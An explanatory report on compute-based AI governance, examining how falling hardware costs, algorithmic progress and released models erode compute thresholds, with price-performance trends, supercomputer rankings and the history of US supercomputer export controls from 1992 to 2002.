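# Compute governance and falling hardware costs: can rules on supercomputers last as consumer devices catch up?

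## What compute rules control and how cheaper hardware affects them

Compute governance means monitoring or restricting artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it uses. A government can regulate the chips, the data centres that house them, or the amount of calculation that goes into a model, and several governments already do. The United States limits exports of powerful chips, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of calculation to train. Most of these rules apply only above a certain number, called a compute threshold.

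The threshold in a compute rule stays fixed until a regulator changes it, while hardware gets cheaper every year. Computing power that once filled a hall may later fit under a desk. A rule written for supercomputers could therefore end up covering gaming computers, or it could still apply only to supercomputers long after smaller machines can do the same harm. Which happens, and how soon, depends heavily on what the rule measures.

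### Operations, speed, training and inference

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures the amount of computing work done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

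Totals of this size matter because of training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) using a huge body of data. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, one of the most capable models of 2023. That is more than 100,000 A100-weeks at full speed. No real training run keeps its chips at full speed. At 30 percent of full speed, the rate they assume in a cost estimate, a developer would need about 27,000 A100s for three months.

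Running one copy of a finished model, which is called inference, takes far less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips per copy, and small models run on one. Serving many users at once takes much more, and Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. A company with millions of customers therefore still needs data centres after training ends, but a person who wants one private copy does not.

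### Why regulators reach for hardware

The standard case for regulating AI through compute comes from the same paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. Compute appeals to regulators because it is detectable (large clusters draw megawatts of power), excludable (whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and made by very few suppliers. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control, since anyone who obtains them can copy them for almost nothing. In early 2024 one company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule confined to them would barely affect ordinary computing.

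They also explain why a regulator might step in at training rather than wait for misuse. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are trained in a few places that are easy to spot. Copies of a finished model need little hardware, so nobody can reliably find them all, and some harms spread far beyond the machine that runs the model. They give the example of a model that helps someone design a new pathogen.

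Sastry and colleagues, leading advocates of compute rules, write that the rules work best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. All three conditions are slowly weakening, the last because researchers are learning to split one training run across several sites. Sastry and colleagues also advise regulators to exempt consumer hardware (gaming cards, laptops, phones), partly to protect privacy. They accept that, as a result, risky capabilities will increasingly come within reach of machines no rule covers.

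### Four things a rule can count

Export controls are mostly based on the speed of a single chip. The United States has measured this in its own units, using millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) until 2006 and total processing performance (TPP) since 2023. These rules are easy to apply because an exporter can check a chip's data sheet, but a buyer may get around them by linking many slower chips.

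A rule can instead be based on the speed of a cluster, which is many chips linked to work on one job. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take less than twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for reporting models. As Heim and Koessler point out, a cluster rule applies to anyone who possesses a cluster above the threshold, whether they use it to train models or only to run them.

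The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to individual models and is measured by the total compute used in one training run. Developers plan large runs carefully, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, and a cloud provider can confirm the amount without seeing the data or the code.

Finally, a rule can be based on the developer's size or spending. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) discusses cost thresholds alongside compute thresholds and defends both as stopgaps until governments can evaluate the risks of models well. At any given time, a compute threshold is roughly equivalent to a cost threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in chip rental and 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million. As prices fall, a fixed cost threshold corresponds to more compute.

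### Cheaper chips, better algorithms, released models

Three different changes go by the name of "AI getting cheaper", and they do different damage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple way to keep the first two apart. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on training compute. Hardware price-performance, *f*ₕ, turns the money into operations, and algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, turns the operations into performance *p*:

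*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Chips and training methods both improve over time, and either can lower the cost of training a model, so a lower cost alone is not enough to tell which one improved. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and Pilz and colleagues attribute the drop to both.

Cheaper chips change only *f*ₕ. Heim and Koessler stress that, with the same methods, a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP of cheap compute is no more capable or dangerous than one trained on 10²⁵ FLOP of expensive compute. As prices fall, more developers can afford the run, so a training threshold still marks the same level of capability for given methods but gradually covers start-ups and universities too. With a spending threshold, falling prices alone don't bring more developers under the rules, but the models that escape them become more capable each year because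 every dollar buys more operations.

Better algorithms act on *f*ₐ. The same FLOP total then yields a more capable model, so a fixed statutory threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability. To keep covering a given level, a regulator has to lower the threshold, which brings in ever smaller developers, while sparing those developers means raising it and letting capable models through.

The formula does not account for released models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone can download this open-weight model and use it without training their own. Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment, but find that the comparison fails for released models because a copy of the weights contains the product of the whole training run, while knowing how a bomb works does not provide the enriched uranium. A training threshold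 can still require the original developer to test the model before release, but it does not restrict the people who download it.

Many newer models perform better when they use more compute to work through a problem before answering. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in this inference compute has about the same effect as a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in training compute. A model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute might then perform like one trained on nearly 10²⁷, although Ord warns that many techniques stop helping well before that point. This makes training thresholds less effective, because a model trained with less compute than the threshold can perform like one trained with more. But running a model this way takes many chips, so a downloaded model that depends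 on long computation is less useful to someone with one gaming card.

The effects on each kind of rule are as follows.

| What the rule counts | Cheaper, faster chips | Better algorithms | Released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip | Ordinary products cross the line | Chips below the line can do more | A permitted chip may be enough to run the model |
| Speed of a cluster | More owners cross the line | Clusters below the line can train capable models | Users need no large cluster unless they serve many people |
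| FLOP of a training run | More developers cross the line | Capable models fall below the line | The rule reaches only the original developer |
| Developer's spending | Capable models fall below the line | Capable models fall below the line | The rule reaches only the original developer |

### What "meaningful" could mean

People may use any of four tests to judge whether a hardware rule is still meaningful, and a rule can pass one while failing another.

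One test of a compute rule is whether it still covers the dangerous systems, some of which it may never have covered. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A biological model trained with that much compute could be dangerous and still fall far below a general threshold.

Another question is whether the rule leaves harmless systems alone. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028; in mid-2024 Heim and Koessler could point to only a handful. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, writes that a threshold set too low covers too many models each year, while one set too high becomes "decorative". How much it matters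 if a rule covers harmless models depends on what the rule requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that registering a model with the government is a small burden. Covering many harmless models is therefore acceptable for a registration rule but not for a ban.

The rule also has to be enforceable. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 were of the size class thought to have trained GPT-4. Inspectors could visit that many sites but not every owner of a gaming card. This is probably the clearest reason why a rule that comes to cover consumer hardware would be hard to sustain, even if its threshold is otherwise well chosen.

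The last test is whether the rule buys useful time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may settle when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads at all. On this view a rule that is certain to decay may still be worth having. *Certified Safe* (2024) contains a forecast that shows how far apart the tests can lie: training a model with the capabilities found at the compute threshold, which then cost over $150 million, would cost $1 million by 2028. As coverage that looks like failure, because a great many organisations can find a million dollars. As delay it is about four years, and whether four years is worth anything depends on what governments and developers do with them. (The figure was a projection from 2024 trends, and nobody should treat it as a measurement.)

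### Decay, or a frontier that moves

Hooker expects current compute thresholds to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hyperdimensional's commentary *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* goes further and argues that thresholds make themselves lose effectiveness faster by giving developers another reason to use less compute. That incentive is real but probably minor, because developers already have very strong reasons to get more out of each chip, as Sastry and colleagues observe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance.

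The opposing expectation is that even as costs fall, new capabilities, including dangerous ones, will appear first among a few companies that regulators can find. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where more people can reach a given level of performance as costs fall, from a performance effect, where everyone gets a better model for the same money. An improvement that lets a small developer match last year's best model also lets the largest developers go beyond it, and those developers have been raising their spending faster than anyone else. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary from the GPT-4 era, adds that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

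Hooker compares a newer small model with an older large one, and both sides expect the newer one to win, so the comparison does not settle their disagreement. They disagree about whether the danger lies at a fixed level of ability or at the frontier. If the worst risks come from the most capable models of the day, controls on large hardware can stay useful for as long as extra compute keeps producing better models. But if a fixed level of ability is enough to help a novice make a pathogen, reaching that level gets cheaper every year, whatever happens at the frontier. Owning a better model then helps only where it can defend against a weaker one. It might do so in cybersecurity, by finding and fixing vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that the same holds in biology, where even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that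 a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

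## Price and performance records: how fast large machines become consumer devices

How long a fixed threshold keeps its original meaning depends on how fast hardware improves. Published estimates of the time it takes computing speed per dollar to double range from 1.7 to 3 years. After ten years, a dollar buys about 59 times as much speed at the faster rate and about 10 times as much at the slower one.

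### Computing speed per dollar

The longest series is in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research institute Epoch AI, which covers 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs draw images in computer games and now also do most AI training. Operations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across the whole set, every 2.07 years for chips popular in machine-learning research, and every 2.95 years for the top chips at each date.

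A newer series tracks what buyers of AI chips actually got for their money. For each quarter from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the performance of the chips sold and divided it by the dollars spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Here *i* runs over 24 kinds of chip. TPP, the measure in current US export rules, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's TPP. In constant 2025 dollars, the average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still lists that figure.

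The interval is wide because growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the newest Nvidia chips in the data. Anyone who fitted the curve in mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year.

A comparison over a longer period supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, which also averages 49 percent a year. Two chips from one company are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that the recent rapid gains made up for the slow years before them.

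Some features of the newer series probably make consumer progress look faster than it is. The series covers data-centre chips, which almost nobody buys for a home. It prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside customer would pay. It measures performance as the peak on the data sheet, which real programs seldom reach. The purchase price also leaves out electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes for a related series.

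Price series measure only the number of operations a dollar buys, which the previous section called *f*ₕ. They don't measure improvements in algorithms or whether a model trained on the cheaper chips is dangerous.

### From first place to last

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, by how fast each solves a large system of linear equations. The list gives a rough idea of how long a machine remains exceptionally fast.

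Japan's Earth Simulator took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2002, and The Register reported its speed on the November 2003 list as 35.86 teraflops (trillion operations per second). The slowest machine on the list ran at 31.1 teraflops in November 2010, according to TOP500's *China Grabs Supercomputing Leadership Spot in Latest Ranking*, and at 50.9 teraflops a year later, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2011). A machine as fast as the Earth Simulator was therefore too slow for the list about nine years after it had ranked first.

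China's Tianhe-1A ranked first in November 2010 with 2.57 petaflops (2,570 teraflops), according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2010). *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) notes that the last machine on the November 2025 list had the same speed. That speed took fifteen years to fall from first place to last, much longer than in the previous example.

The lag grew because the speed of the last machine on the list now rises more slowly. eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends* reported that this speed grew 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55 percent a year after that, reaching 204.3 teraflops in late 2015. By November 2026 it was 2,857 teraflops, according to Weng (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese report on the newest list, which means it has grown about 27 percent a year since 2015.

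Slower chips are only part of the explanation. The November 2026 list had 27 new machines, the fewest in its history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the drop to AI data centres, which are taking the new hardware. The list increasingly represents scientific computing, and it omits many of the machines that AI rules are meant to cover. The fifteen-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI cluster stays exceptional.

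A supercomputer's speed takes longer to reach desktops than the machine takes to fall off the TOP500 list, and how much longer depends on the precision of the arithmetic. According to TOP500, ASCI Red, the first machine to reach one teraflop, led the list from June 1997. A home computer can now match that speed, 28 years later, because Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090 of January 2025, has a peak of about 1.64 teraflops in the same 64-bit arithmetic. The wait looks shorter with less precise 32-bit numbers. The RTX 3090, a gaming card released in 2020, has a 32-bit peak of 35.6 teraflops, almost exactly the score of the Earth Simulator, which took the lead 18 years earlier. In 64-bit arithmetic, however, the Earth Simulator is still about 22 times faster than the RTX 5090.

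### System X and the number format

One machine shows how much the choice of format matters. In 2003 Virginia Tech, an American university, built a supercomputer called System X from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for $5.2 million. TOP500 lists it in third place that November, with a measured speed of 10.28 teraflops and a theoretical peak of 17.6. (The often-quoted figure of 12.25 teraflops belongs to a rebuilt version from 2004.)

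The RTX 5090 went on sale at $1,999. Nvidia lists its peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic as 104.8 teraflops, about ten times System X's measured speed. This comparison somewhat overstates the card's advantage, because TOP500 tested System X only in 64-bit arithmetic and most processors run faster on shorter numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, the card's peak speed is only 1.64 teraflops, which is one sixty-fourth of its 32-bit speed and about one-eleventh of System X's 64-bit peak.

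A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number three or four. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much more rounding, and shorter numbers need less storage and processing, so AI developers have moved steadily towards them, according to Epoch AI's notes to its database of over 180 AI chips.

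According to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090 gaming card has a small number of 64-bit units so that programs that need them still run correctly. The card is slow in 64-bit arithmetic because Nvidia used the chip area for other things, but it could design a gaming card with a different balance. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the RTX 5090 has special units with a peak of 209.5 teraflops.

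Supercomputer rankings also depend on the number format. On the June 2026 list, China's LineShine came first in 64-bit arithmetic with 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), but TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) places it fourth on a second test, which allows shorter numbers for part of the work. A SoftBank machine in Japan, 21st on the main list, ran 24.4 times faster on the second test than on the first.

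Whether a gaming card has caught up with an old supercomputer depends on the job. Gaming cards passed System X years ago for AI, but they still haven't for simulations that need 64-bit precision throughout. The RTX 5090 would rate as a modest device under a rule based on 64-bit speed, but as more than a hundred times faster under a rule based on 16-bit speed.

### One gaming card and 10²⁵ operations

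Suppose the owner of an RTX 5090 tried to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The card's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a generous assumption is that training keeps it 40 percent busy:

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 4,000 years

To finish in a single year, one card would have to be about 4,000 times faster, which takes twelve doublings. If card speed doubles every 2.2 years, that will take about 26 years, until the early 2050s. The closest published rate comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), which measured the 16-bit speed of individual chips rather than their speed per dollar. Other rates give quite different answers.

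| Assumed doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Years until one card needs one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | Performance per dollar of AI chips, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 20 |
| 2.3 years | 16-bit speed of individual AI chips (Rahman) | 27 |
| 2.8 years | 16-bit speed of Nvidia's top gaming cards, 2020 to 2025 | 33 |
| 2.95 years | Performance per dollar of top GPUs, 2006 to 2021 (Epoch AI) | 35 |
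| 6.6 years | The step from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 alone | 78 |

The first and fourth rows use rates per dollar, so they apply to a card only if its price stays constant. The last row is based on a single product generation and is most useful as a sign of how uncertain the others are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compares the 27 percent gain from the RTX 4090 to the 5090 with 132 percent one generation earlier.

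All of these figures also assume that exponential progress continues for decades and that the card runs without a break. Because they leave out improvements in algorithms, the dates are estimates of when one card could reach a legal threshold, not of when a home computer could train a model as capable as GPT-4.

Anyone who wanted to train such a model would use many cards rather than wait for a single card to become fast enough. Each doubling in the number of cards replaces one doubling in the speed of each card, so using eight cards would bring the date forward by about seven years. In theory, 4,000 of today's cards could do the job in one year. At the launch price they would cost $8 million, close to the $7 million in chip rental that Heim and Koessler estimated for the same amount of compute. At Nvidia's rated 575 watts each, they would draw 2.3 megawatts, which would make the collection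 a data centre even though the cards are consumer products.

A single card is slowly approaching the fixed threshold but falling further behind the frontier. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, compared with 36 percent a year for the speed of a chip. The ratio between the largest runs and what a single card can do therefore grows by a factor of almost four every year, which is reassuring only if the danger lies at the frontier.

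### Memory and the links between cards

The single-card sum also leaves out memory. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for every piece of text, and that an efficient run uses about twenty pieces of text per parameter. If *N* is the number of parameters, then

6 × *N* × 20*N* = 10²⁵, so *N* ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹

A model with about 290 billion parameters takes up about 580 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. Training also requires storing the values used to adjust each parameter. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, the total is about 4.6 terabytes, the memory of about 145 cards.

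The owner could still do the run by keeping most of the model in ordinary computer memory or on disk and moving it through the card in pieces, or by training a smaller model on more text, which usually gives a less capable model for the same compute. But the calculation assumes that moving the pieces takes no time, which becomes less plausible as the card gets faster.

Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic speed. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces an Epoch AI study of AI hardware, puts the doubling time of both memory capacity and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) at about four years, compared with 2.3 years for arithmetic speed. Capacity has grown even more slowly in gaming cards. Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, memory grew only from 24 to 32 gigabytes, while 32-bit speed almost tripled and bandwidth nearly doubled. A single card would hold the whole 4.6 terabytes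 in about 29 years if capacity doubled every four years, or in about 75 years at the pace of those two gaming cards. The slow growth in gaming cards may be partly for commercial reasons, since Nvidia also sells chips with far more memory to data centres at much higher prices.

Linking many gaming cards solves the capacity problem, but the cards must constantly exchange results during training, and their connections are slower than those between data-centre chips. Nvidia's specifications list PCI Express 5.0, the standard connection inside a personal computer, as the RTX 5090's link to other hardware. The H100, a data-centre chip, has a dedicated link called NVLink with seven times that bandwidth. A thousand gaming cards can therefore match a data-centre cluster's theoretical arithmetic speed but train a large model much more slowly, because they spend more time waiting for data from each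 other. The disadvantage is smaller for jobs that split into independent parts, and it matters little for running a finished model that fits on one card.

### The price rise of 2026

Gaming cards got more expensive in 2026. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), part of a monthly series, records the lowest in-stock price of each model in ten countries, so overpriced luxury versions can't explain the increase. Prices rose 35 percent in the three months to the start of November. Even the RTX 5050, a basic model, went from $310 to $420 in the United States in one month, though it rose much less in most of the other countries.

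The price of the top card, the RTX 5090, rose most. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gave its launch price in January 2025 as $1,999. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* reports a minimum price two and a half times as high, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* mentions prices of $9,000. At $5,000, a dollar buys 60 percent less computing speed than it did at launch. If speed per dollar doubles every 2.95 years, the long-run rate for top GPUs, that price rise cancels almost four years of progress.

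Memory costs are at least part of the reason GPU prices have risen. In *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, Bendle (2026) blamed more expensive memory chips and a lack of discounts, and TechSpot mentioned reports that supplies of the RTX 5090 were severely limited. In November, Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, expected Nvidia to raise the recommended price of some cards by up to $500.

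For consumers, the shortage has interrupted the trend and partly reversed it. It is unclear whether the same happened in data centres, because Epoch AI's quarterly series ends in December 2025, before the sharpest price rises. The series shows rapid improvement up to that point. Earlier chip shortages ended when manufacturers added capacity, and this one may well end the same way, but a forecast that assumes steady price declines can easily be wrong by several years.

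Higher prices slow the spread of compute because fewer people can afford a card or a training run, but they don't change which chips a speed-based rule covers. A card that exceeds the speed threshold at $2,000 still exceeds it at $5,000.

### How much more efficient chips can become

Household electricity supply limits how much power a consumer card can use, and the RTX 5090 already draws 575 watts. A card drawing that much and averaging 40 percent of its peak speed would need a peak of about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per watt to perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives the H100's efficiency as 1.4 × 10¹², a thousand times less. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, closing that gap would take about 20 years. The study reproduced by Longterm Wiki gives a doubling time of three years for AI chip efficiency,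 and at that rate it would take about 30.

Recent gaming cards show why it is risky to assume either rate will continue. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090, 32-bit speed per watt rose by about 80 percent, partly because Nvidia moved to a more advanced manufacturing process. Nvidia built the RTX 5090 on the same process as the 4090. It made the chip 23 percent larger and raised the power by 28 percent, but speed rose by 27 percent, so speed per watt did not improve. Nvidia writes of "Moore's Law coming to an end". Moore's Law is the long-running trend of fitting more transistors on a chip.

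Using shorter number formats has also helped, but they can only be shortened a few more times. The RTX 5090 can already run some AI calculations on 4-bit numbers, and a number needs at least one bit.

Silicon chips will probably reach practical limits well before the thermodynamic one. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The hypothetical card would use roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, enough to erase about 250,000 bits at that minimum. But transistors can only shrink so far, and moving data along wires takes energy too. It is uncertain when chips will reach these practical limits, and the timing could move the single-card date by decades or put it off for good.

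If efficiency stopped improving at the H100's level, a one-year run of 10²⁵ FLOP would draw about 570 kilowatts for the chips alone, as much as about 570 average American homes. Cheaper chips would let more organisations pay for such a run, but an inspector could still look for the electricity it uses. A tenfold improvement in efficiency would cut the power to 57 kilowatts, which a small office building could supply, and make the run much harder to find.

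## The US export controls on supercomputers, 1992 to 2023

The US export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for today's compute rules. To keep fast computers out of foreign weapons programmes, the government required exporters to get a licence for any computer above a set speed. It kept raising this threshold because ordinary computers kept catching up with it.

Supercomputer exports were once easy to control. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a history written for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) write that before the 1990s only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. By the late 1990s a foreign laboratory could get computing power similar to a supercomputer's by linking personal computers that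 needed no export licence.

### MTOPS and the four tiers

From 1991 the Commerce Department measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, the department's licensing office, describes how exporters calculated this figure. They worked out each processor's speed, adjusted it for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. This theoretical speed could differ considerably from the speed on a real program. An Intel 386, a common personal-computer chip of the late 1980s, rated about 6 MTOPS.

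In 1992, any computer of 195 MTOPS or more counted as a supercomputer. Two years later, the United States and Japan agreed to raise the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS, although the United States had wanted 2,000.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) replaced the single limit with different limits for four groups of countries. Close allies such as Japan and most of Western Europe were in tier 1 and could buy computers of any speed. Buyers in tier 2, which included South Korea, Poland and most of Latin America, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered about 50 countries that worried American officials more, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers above 2,000. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

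Most of the later argument was about tier 3, and the table follows its limits from 1996 on.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Who needed a licence above it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Buyers in almost every country | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Buyers in almost every country | New agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Military buyers in tier 3 | Risk of use in weapons programmes |
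| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | Such machines would be widely available within two years |
| Announced July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | "Rapid evolution of computer technology" |
| Announced February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | "Continuing technological advancement" |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | Computers of 26,000 MTOPS expected in early 2001 |
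| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | "Rapid technological advances" |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | Servers of about 190,000 MTOPS expected in early 2002 |

The limit rose from 195 to 190,000 in ten years, a factor of 974, or almost ten doublings. The rows cover different buyers, so a doubling every year is only a rough summary. For civilian buyers in tier 3, the limit rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, doubling every 15 months. For military buyers in the same countries, it doubled every 11 months, partly because the government stopped treating them separately from civilian buyers in 2000. For most of the world the limit disappeared, in 1996 for tier 1 and in 2001 for tier 2, when the Bureau of Export Administration (2001) merged tier 2 into tier 1.

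The civilian limit also rose unevenly. In the two and a half years from July 1999, it doubled about every seven months, much faster than chips have ever improved.

### A floor and a ceiling

The 1996 limits rested largely on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart of Stanford University wrote for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They looked for a floor, the speed below which computers are too widespread for a government to control, and a ceiling, the speed at which important military uses begin. A limit makes sense only between the two, and if the floor rises above the ceiling, there is nothing left worth controlling.

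The gap between the computers that could not be controlled and those needed for many military uses was already narrow. Goodman and colleagues judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled in 1995, and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be beyond control by 1997. They found many military uses at about 7,000 MTOPS and more at 10,000 and above. If the level below which computers could not be controlled doubled every year, it would rise from 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS in about six months.

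Some uses needed much faster computers, so the ceiling differed by use. McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce a list from the Stanford group's work, in which computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS were enough to design a strike aircraft, while simulating a nuclear blast took 10,000 to 21,000. Three-dimensional modelling of nuclear weapons took 46,000 to 76,000, and some sonar processing took more than 120,000. A rising floor would therefore pass these uses one at a time, and a control could still restrict the most demanding ones after it had stopped working for the rest.

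Goodman and colleagues used six factors to judge whether a government could control a computer: its power, its size, its price, how easily an owner could upgrade it, how many the maker sold, and whether the maker sold directly or through resellers. They argued that a model became uncontrollable after about two years on the open market, because by then the first owners were replacing their machines and the maker no longer knew where the old ones went.

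*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found no empirical evidence for the study's claim that computers at a certain speed were "uncontrollable". The study argued that tracking computers cost too much but never estimated the cost. Its cut-offs for the six factors were so vague that tracking could become difficult at 200 sales or at several thousand. It also described only American military uses, although it was supposed to assess what other countries could do with such machines. Officials then set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the speed that the study called uncontrollable, and couldn't explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

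GAO also looked for foreign suppliers of the computers and found few. American companies dominated the world market, and their main rivals were three firms in Japan, which had its own export controls. China's own machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS, as far as American officials could confirm, and Russia had probably never built one faster than 2,000. The Commerce Department replied that foreign supply was a Cold War concept that made little sense in open markets.

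The two sides were partly arguing about different things. GAO showed that China and Russia could hardly get fast computers except from firms in the United States and its close allies, but this doesn't mean the American firms could keep track of what they sold. In the two best-known diversions of the time, the computers were American and the controls failed in the sales channel. GAO was right that nobody had measured how many computers were diverted, but the Stanford argument about resale was at least plausible.

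### Limits based on next year's computers

Officials set the limit just above the speed of the fastest ordinary computers they expected to see soon. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how they chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Industry told the government to expect a 6,100 MTOPS chip that autumn, a four-processor computer of about 24,000 MTOPS, and widely available eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001. Officials added a small margin to the last figure.

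The National Defense Authorization Act of 1998 required the President to report to Congress, before raising the limit, on whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The President's report of August 2000 mentioned 22 military uses but did not assess the effect of any particular use on national security. A follow-up by the Stanford group listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran at between 20,000 and 28,000, the range that the new limit opened to civilian buyers.

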